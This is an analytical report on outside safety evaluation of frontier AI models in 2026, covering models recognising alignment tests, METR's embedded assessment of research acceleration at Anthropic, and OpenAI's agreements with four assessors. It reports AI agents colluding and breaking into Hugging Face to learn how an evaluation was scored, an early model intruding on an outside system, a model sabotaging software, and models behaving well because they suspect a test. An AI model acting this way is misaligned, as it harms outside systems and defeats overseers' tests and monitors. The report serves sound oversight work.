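Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at telling tests from real use (guessing would give 50% in the second row), but it said it was being tested less often. An evaluator who counted only these mentions would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved. Apollo saw frequent mentions in the same model that winter, so the rate also depends on the test, and perhaps on the model version.

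In December 2026 AISI published a much higher figure for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test for misbehaviour), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. An evaluator can't simply rely on the other 4%, because those runs may have given the model little opportunity to misbehave.

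To judge whether Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from ordinary work, an evaluator needs to know how often it suspects a test in each. If the model also had this suspicion in 96% of its ordinary jobs, the suspicion would not distinguish the two, and good behaviour in the test would be a fair guide to behaviour in use. The 96% figure does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, that it behaved better as a result, or that it would misbehave elsewhere.

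Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is closer to what an overseer wants to know. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because the choice might have been to refuse a harmful request or only to word an answer more carefully.

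Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models from other developers.

### Harm that comes before the final version

Even a test that no model could recognise would miss harm done before the tested version existed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

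Apollo Research cites the break-in as something that tests of a model's final version could not have caught. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. A tester who receives only the final version learns nothing about those procedures.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't prove that an outside evaluator with earlier access would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own staff had that access and did not prevent it. Apollo also has a stake in the argument, since it has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator.

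Testing an early version has a different drawback, because the developer may change the model afterwards. Apollo Research had recommended that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and it later compared that version with the released one. The released version schemed half as often in tests that gave it no goal and no nudge, but there was no significant change in tests that strongly pressed a goal on it. Apollo said it was still uncertain whether its recommendation had been adequate or overly cautious.

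AISI has suggested testing a model repeatedly, when it passes the previous best during training, after it gets a major update or new tools, and when outside advances might unlock new abilities. A favourable finding would then hold only until the system changed.

### More realistic tests

The obvious response to evaluation awareness is to build tests that look more like real work. These give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, and an evaluator can measure the improvement. For example, a model that once picked out the test 80% of the time might fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

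Anthropic partly did this by taking 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to its coding assistant and rerunning them with Opus 4.6, and it flagged no sabotage. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 3,000, or higher if the check can miss cases. Ordinary requests may also give a model little reason to sabotage anything. A test that supplies a reason tends to look contrived, and nobody has shown that evaluators can keep making such tests convincing as models improve.

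### Evidence from actual use

Evaluators can also study what models do in real work, where there is no test to recognise. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* argues for collecting many mild examples of scheming to learn how often it happens, instead of waiting for one clear-cut case. Evaluators could then compare how models behave in tests with how they behave in real work.

It works only if someone can find the bad cases. In January 2026, the month Apollo first got access, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this incident. Staff found it in August,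 after assembling records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Apollo could not have known about the break-in, and neither could METR when it was reassured by the model's first weeks of public use. The break-in happened during testing, not public use, but it went unnoticed in the developer's own records for about seven months. An overseer told that there are no known incidents should therefore ask who looked for them and how.

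Evaluators can estimate how much a search misses by testing it on examples that people have already identified. AISI did this with its detector in a study of cheating in its own tests, and then described its counts as lower bounds. The search may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

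### Model internals and training records

Evaluators who examine a model's internal activity can find unstated awareness of being tested, and Anthropic found high rates of it in Opus 4.6. Researchers can then suppress this awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. No one has proven that these methods find every form of awareness, or that suppressing it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need this access, because a deceptive model that recognised tests could look benign in all of them.

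Training records may contain evidence that the finished model no longer shows. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders test versions of the model saved during training, inspect the training data and tasks, and read a log of what the developer changed when something looked wrong. The log matters because a developer that responds to each warning sign with more training may remove the signs without removing the cause.

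Such records can contain facts that tests of the final version would be unlikely to reveal. For example, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let Opus 4.6's private reasoning affect its rewards in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Outsiders could also do much of this work during training, so it need not delay a release.

Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training than afterwards, but says it is very uncertain. Nobody has seen a scheming model emerge in practice, so even an evaluator with perfect access would not know how to test for one correctly. Apollo also does not know how much corrective training is too much. It hopes to develop the methods by working with developers, including in the pilot at OpenAI announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

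### What to ask about the method

An overseer can first check whether the test has ever caught a model misbehaving. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to write software for a purpose it was likely to dislike. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes sabotaged the software, while Opus 4.6 and two other newer models did not. The test can therefore detect sabotage in at least one model, which has not been shown for many tests. But Anthropic calls the scenario somewhat leading and contrived, so the newer models may have passed because they recognised it as a test.

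The evaluator should be able to say how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, and how its behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Counting how often the model mentions a test measures neither of these.

It also helps to ask whether the test measures what a model can do or what it tends to do. Apollo admits that its scheming tests mix the two in ways that are hard to separate. A low score might reflect good behaviour or a lack of capability, and only good behaviour is likely to stay reassuring as models improve.

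Test recognition can also undermine findings that compare models. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reports no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. If those models also behaved well only because they recognised the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could match them and still be dangerous.

The overseer should ask whether people or AI models ran the analysis. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand.

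Finally, the evaluator should say in advance what would make it withhold an opinion. Apollo's refusal to give one in January is a reason to take its other findings more seriously. But it also meant that anyone deciding whether to release Opus 4.6 had to wait for the further experiments or go ahead without Apollo's opinion.

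## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

METR and Apollo Research had both argued that answering some of the most important questions about a model requires evidence from inside the company that trains it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators that kind of access. By then, a METR team had spent several weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its answer on November 5, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

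### The pledge and the bank supervisors

Amodei made the promise in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reprints the passage. Amodei wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei thought nobody could verify a company's promise to slow down without such a team, and he committed Anthropic to hosting one whether or not its competitors did the same.

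He cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. METR's staff also worked on site, but a bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't make them leave. In the United States, the supervisor's reports are confidential, but they go to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

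### What Anthropic offered in October

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic said it encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

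Anthropic also gave up the right to block publication, a right it had held over METR's reviews earlier in the year. It can still require METR to redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of how it designs its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

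These terms are considerably better for the public than the terms of the November assessment, which had started two months before the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR had described this approach to transparency in a separate post on October 14.

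The November redactions are therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic will behave under the October terms. A description of a model's design would fall within the narrow categories, but it's less clear whether a forecast of research progress would.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Together they did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would in that period, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

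According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and relied on Anthropic's test scores for them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate. Most but not all of the team agreed with the central estimate.

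Part of the evidence was a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

Acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

The result was 1.9, so Anthropic's models gained about as much in the most recent year as they would have in nearly two years at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

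The figure fell to 1.4 with models from every developer included. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The internal models' scores, which someone tracking only public releases would not have had, make that explanation hard to sustain.

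### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff at Anthropic had no consensus, and one researcher there thought hiring was the biggest cause.

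Employees' own estimates of their productivity gains were much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight, which seems right. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail. Programmers in an earlier METR study also thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason to be wary of such polls.

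AI was also still mainly helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence behind them. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

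The missing evidence matters most for predicting what happens next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. To dispute this, an outsider would need to know which bottlenecks METR considered and how close Anthropic was to each, but Anthropic withheld those details.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

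This is a better reason for the redactions than ordinary commercial secrecy. If AI development is already dangerously fast, as Amodei argued in September, it makes little sense to publish a list of what makes it faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how many of them Anthropic would have made for safety alone. Neither motive justifies withholding the material from a regulator bound to secrecy.

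Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An auditor would call this a scope limitation imposed by the client. METR properly disclosed it and drew no conclusion. But Amodei had said that embedded evaluators would verify safety commitments, and how much computing power a company devotes to safety is an obvious thing for them to verify.

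### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

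METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean that the figure was 1.3 and years from reaching two, when the company privately thought it might already have passed two. The stability declaration for the dam at Brumadinho also left out the number. When a company reports that it is below a threshold, an overseer should ask for the estimate and its range.

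METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the assessment, METR employee Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

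METR's headline figure doesn't settle this, because it compares Anthropic's current pace of research with its past pace. Anthropic's August statement instead compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2, and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would now be 1.2, so AI is making the research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

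The same calculation would give about 2.1 if the pace had tripled, and about 1.2 if it had risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level. These results assume that AI gave no help before October 2025, and any help it did give would raise them. "Plausible" therefore seems a fair word for someone with only the published figures, and METR had seen much more than that.

### One report, two readers

Anthropic's board or a regulator with the power to demand the unredacted assessment could ask for it. Everyone else has the conclusions, the benchmark analysis and a description of what was left out.

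| Question | Reader with the full assessment | Public reader |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic improving its models faster? | Benchmark scores, plus internal measures of progress | Benchmark scores, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | The evidence for and against each explanation | METR's estimate of about 80% |
| Will the acceleration continue? | Bottlenecks and internal forecasts | METR's statement that it found no obvious bottleneck |
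| How does Anthropic divide its computing power? | Nothing from METR | Nothing from METR |

A board could reasonably rely on the assessment to decide whether to treat the early warning threshold as crossed. It could read the passages behind the 80%, ask METR which of them mattered most, and ask Anthropic's researchers why they disagreed. It could also demand the figures on computing power. It should not treat the matter as settled, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it too.

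The public can rely on the finding that Anthropic is speeding up, since the published scores support it and Anthropic says much the same. It has much less reason to rely on the 80% or on the apparent lack of bottlenecks. A law that took effect when AI doubled the pace of research would need evidence that a court or a rival company could examine, and the public version doesn't contain enough.

The news coverage was less careful than METR's assessment. AP (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a fair one-sentence summary, but it leaves out that the true figure might be 1.3 times and that the best evidence was secret.

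How much the redactions matter to a public reader depends on how much that reader trusts METR. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full assessment would convince a careful regulator that there is an 80% chance Anthropic has crossed its threshold, and that a public reader starts at 50%. If the reader is 90% sure that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and would otherwise stay at 50%, they end up at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%, so the redactions make little difference. A reader who is only 30% sure ends up at 59%.

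The regulator also has to trust METR somewhat, but it can replace part of that trust by reading. Everyone else has to rely mostly on METR's independence.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, which Gyges considers too few even to record what a company of thousands is doing. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes.

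Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models that would otherwise cost millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a programme at RAND, a research organisation. RAND got the money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

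METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. It acknowledges the free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data in this assessment. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money from other sources, METR could presumably buy its own tokens, which would remove an easy objection.

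The comparison with accountants sets a stricter standard than IESBA's rules for outside experts, who must disclose such ties but need not be as independent as the auditor. However, those experts' work reaches the public through an auditor, whereas METR publishes its own opinion and the public relies on it directly, so Gyges has a reasonable case for the stricter standard.

During the assessment, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An audit firm would normally take the person off the audit while the talks lasted, which is safer but harder for a team this small.

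The argument about staff numbers holds for supervision, because six people can't watch everything that happens at Anthropic. If the public thinks of them as bank supervisors, it will expect too much. The argument is weaker for this assessment, because the equivalent of two and a half people, with the right records, produced a useful estimate on one question.

Gyges is most persuasive on revocable access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and Anthropic showed with the check on computing power that it could withdraw part of the work midway. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR is fairly independent financially, but it can't really be independent operationally because it can do this kind of work only while Anthropic gives it access.

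So far METR does not seem to have deferred to Anthropic. It disclosed the abandoned check, disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, and told readers that the company had removed the best evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the estimate of two probably did not just reflect what the team already believed.

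The estimate is a weaker test of METR's independence than it looks, because Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR reached a major conclusion that Anthropic strongly disputed.

### A second reader for the redacted evidence

Investors don't see an auditor's working papers either. They can still put some trust in the auditor's opinion, partly because PCAOB inspectors can examine those papers and have often found faults in them. No such inspector examines METR's files. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. This would be cheap and worth doing, but an accounting firm would struggle to judge whether METR had interpreted an estimate of algorithmic progress correctly.

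A government body with technical staff could read the full assessment in confidence and tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, without helping any rival developer. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it is also one of METR's funders, so its American counterpart might be a better choice. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

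A second reader would still have no agreed standard for judging METR's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity before the assessment came out, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. She says the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks a field in this state can't develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't inspect. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Another team could repeat METR's benchmark analysis if it had the scores, but repeating the judgment that AI caused 80%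 of the acceleration would take another eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to agree to it.

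## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Two months later, OpenAI announced its first four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

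An auditor would read these agreements like an engagement letter, checking what question each assessor has to answer, what access it gets, when the answer is due and who receives it. The table draws on the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
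| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | What do a model's internals reveal about how its training is going? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | How well do OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| Access | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems, some researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
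| Duration | Four months, with six people | A continuing collaboration | A first phase covering one run | Six weeks from early December |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI, a committee of its foundation's board, and the public |
| Publication | Two reports | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Under the programme's general publication rules | One report, on released models only |

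Only three of the four agreements should count as outside assessments, because Goodfire is helping OpenAI with its safety work rather than auditing it. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may still do more for safety than a public report would, because researchers who learn early that a training run has gone wrong have time to fix it.

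METR's first assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI selected the run, which it calls "our largest". Choosing by size leaves little room to pick a flattering run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

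### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for "subversion," which means a model undermining the methods that its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
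4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the rest. The format follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A reader who knows the claim in advance can tell whether the evaluator tested it or an easier one.

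The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, OpenAI would see clean tests and clean logs whether or not it was planning any. So it makes sense to read Apollo's finding on the fourth claim before its findings on the second and third.

All four claims are also so broad that confirming any of them requires looking nearly everywhere, while a single counterexample would refute it. This is why an early December dispute over how much Apollo could examine matters so much. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give.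 He was disappointed that Apollo had gone public while the two sides were still talking.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that training rewarded subversion somewhere. If it did, the fault is in one of ten equally likely parts of the training, and Apollo would be sure to find it by examining that part. After Apollo examines one part and finds nothing, the chance is still about 28%. It falls to about 18% after five clean parts and reaches zero only after all ten. A narrow assessment could therefore uncover something alarming, but finding nothing would provide little reassurance.

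OpenAI had announced access to "selected public and unreleased models," in the plural, so if Meinke is right, Apollo is getting less than announced. Chen's reported reply doesn't specify how much access Apollo will get, and the word "initial" allows for more later. Auditors agree on the scope in writing before work starts to avoid this kind of dispute, but "selected" doesn't specify how many models are included or who selects them.

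### What OpenAI may remove

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings is useful because it gives Apollo grounds to object. But it is hard to enforce, since it depends on OpenAI's motive for a redaction rather than the content removed. Nearly everything Apollo sees inside OpenAI will be confidential, so the company could usually give a legitimate reason for removing an embarrassing passage. Anthropic's October terms with METR are easier to enforce because they list the permitted categories of redaction in advance. Apollo's terms are still better than OpenAI's June terms with METR, which required OpenAI's communications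 and legal staff to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Removing evidence from a report can change what its findings mean. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they tested and share the available evidence that the result is valid. One of its examples is Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn the skill. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. The playbook treats these signs of suspicion as a reason for caution about the finding that the model didn't underperform. If OpenAI had redacted them, the rest of the report would have been accurate but much too reassuring.

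Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is therefore the most valuable term for an outside reader. Apollo can say that the missing evidence was essential, in which case the reader has to take the conclusion mostly on trust, or that the published evidence is enough to support the conclusion, which the reader can check.

Transluce faces a wider restriction. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information," and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. If the released models behaved well and the internal one lied to its testers, the public report would include only the favorable results.

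Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a committee member could rely on its work for a decision about an internal model, but the public could not. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor would call this a list of scope limitations, and it is far more useful than a general warning that access was incomplete.

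OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that someone could exploit. But the public may then first read about a problem after OpenAI has dealt with it, so the assessors' report should give the date of the finding and describe the model as it was then. Otherwise readers will judge OpenAI's safety work partly by fixes that the assessors prompted.

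### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

Apollo cannot publish information just because an approved employee provided it. Apollo must either get a formal attestation from OpenAI, in which the company vouches for the information, or establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

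There is a good case for this rule. Employees misremember things and talk about projects they know only second-hand, and a formal request gives the company a reason to check. Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure was wrong, and its staff discovered this only when METR pressed for details. OpenAI would also find it harder to disown an attested statement than an engineer's casual remark.

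OpenAI chooses what to attest to, so a report can mislead even if nobody lies. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten important things, six reassuring and four worrying. OpenAI attests to the six and to one of the four, and Apollo confirms another of the worrying ones from the records. The report will then contain all six reassuring facts but only two of the four worrying ones. Readers should check how many attestations OpenAI declined and on what subjects.

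Attestation also still relies on the company's word. A fact that Apollo established from training records deserves more weight than one that OpenAI only attested to, so the reports would be more useful if they distinguished between the two.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few approved people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to guess who mentioned it, and its employees had a recent reason to worry about that.

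### The three dismissed researchers

About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. They were suspected of sharing confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without following procedures. The evaluator was apparently METR, since Korbak had been its technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

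In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. They said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case seems to have been different. She had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had already asked OpenAI to remove, and she reported it within minutes.

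An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI is entitled to control what information leaves the company, especially when some of it could help attackers. But if the rules were changing week by week, both sides could believe they were acting properly.

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they make it harder for evaluators to learn what OpenAI has not shown them. An evaluator can request a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists. It might find a mention in OpenAI's Slack, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to it. They therefore have to rely on employees, who in her words "help you find your blind spots." Employees who aren't sure what would get them fired will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

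Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. The list of approved employees partly does this, since people on it know they have permission to talk. But people who know about a problem may not be on it. OpenAI could let evaluators add a few names drawn at random from the relevant teams, which would give quieter employees the same protection.

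### The evaluators' own conditions

Two months before the agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. OpenAI's terms meet some of them.

| Condition | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and controls its text apart from redactions, but OpenAI must approve its staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
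| Several organisations with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Four organisations with different specialities |
| Openness about methods and terms, unfiltered contact with the board, and narrow, time-limited redactions | Apollo and Transluce can describe their restrictions, and Transluce can go directly to a board committee, but redactions can cover confidential information in general |
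| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce doesn't depend on a fee, but its planned follow-up in 2027 needs OpenAI's cooperation |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the Forum's letter in September, and by November Transluce had accepted less than the letter's minimum. It was probably right to, because the public learns more from a limited assessment with published limits than from a refusal. But other companies will notice that evaluators are willing to work below their own minimum.

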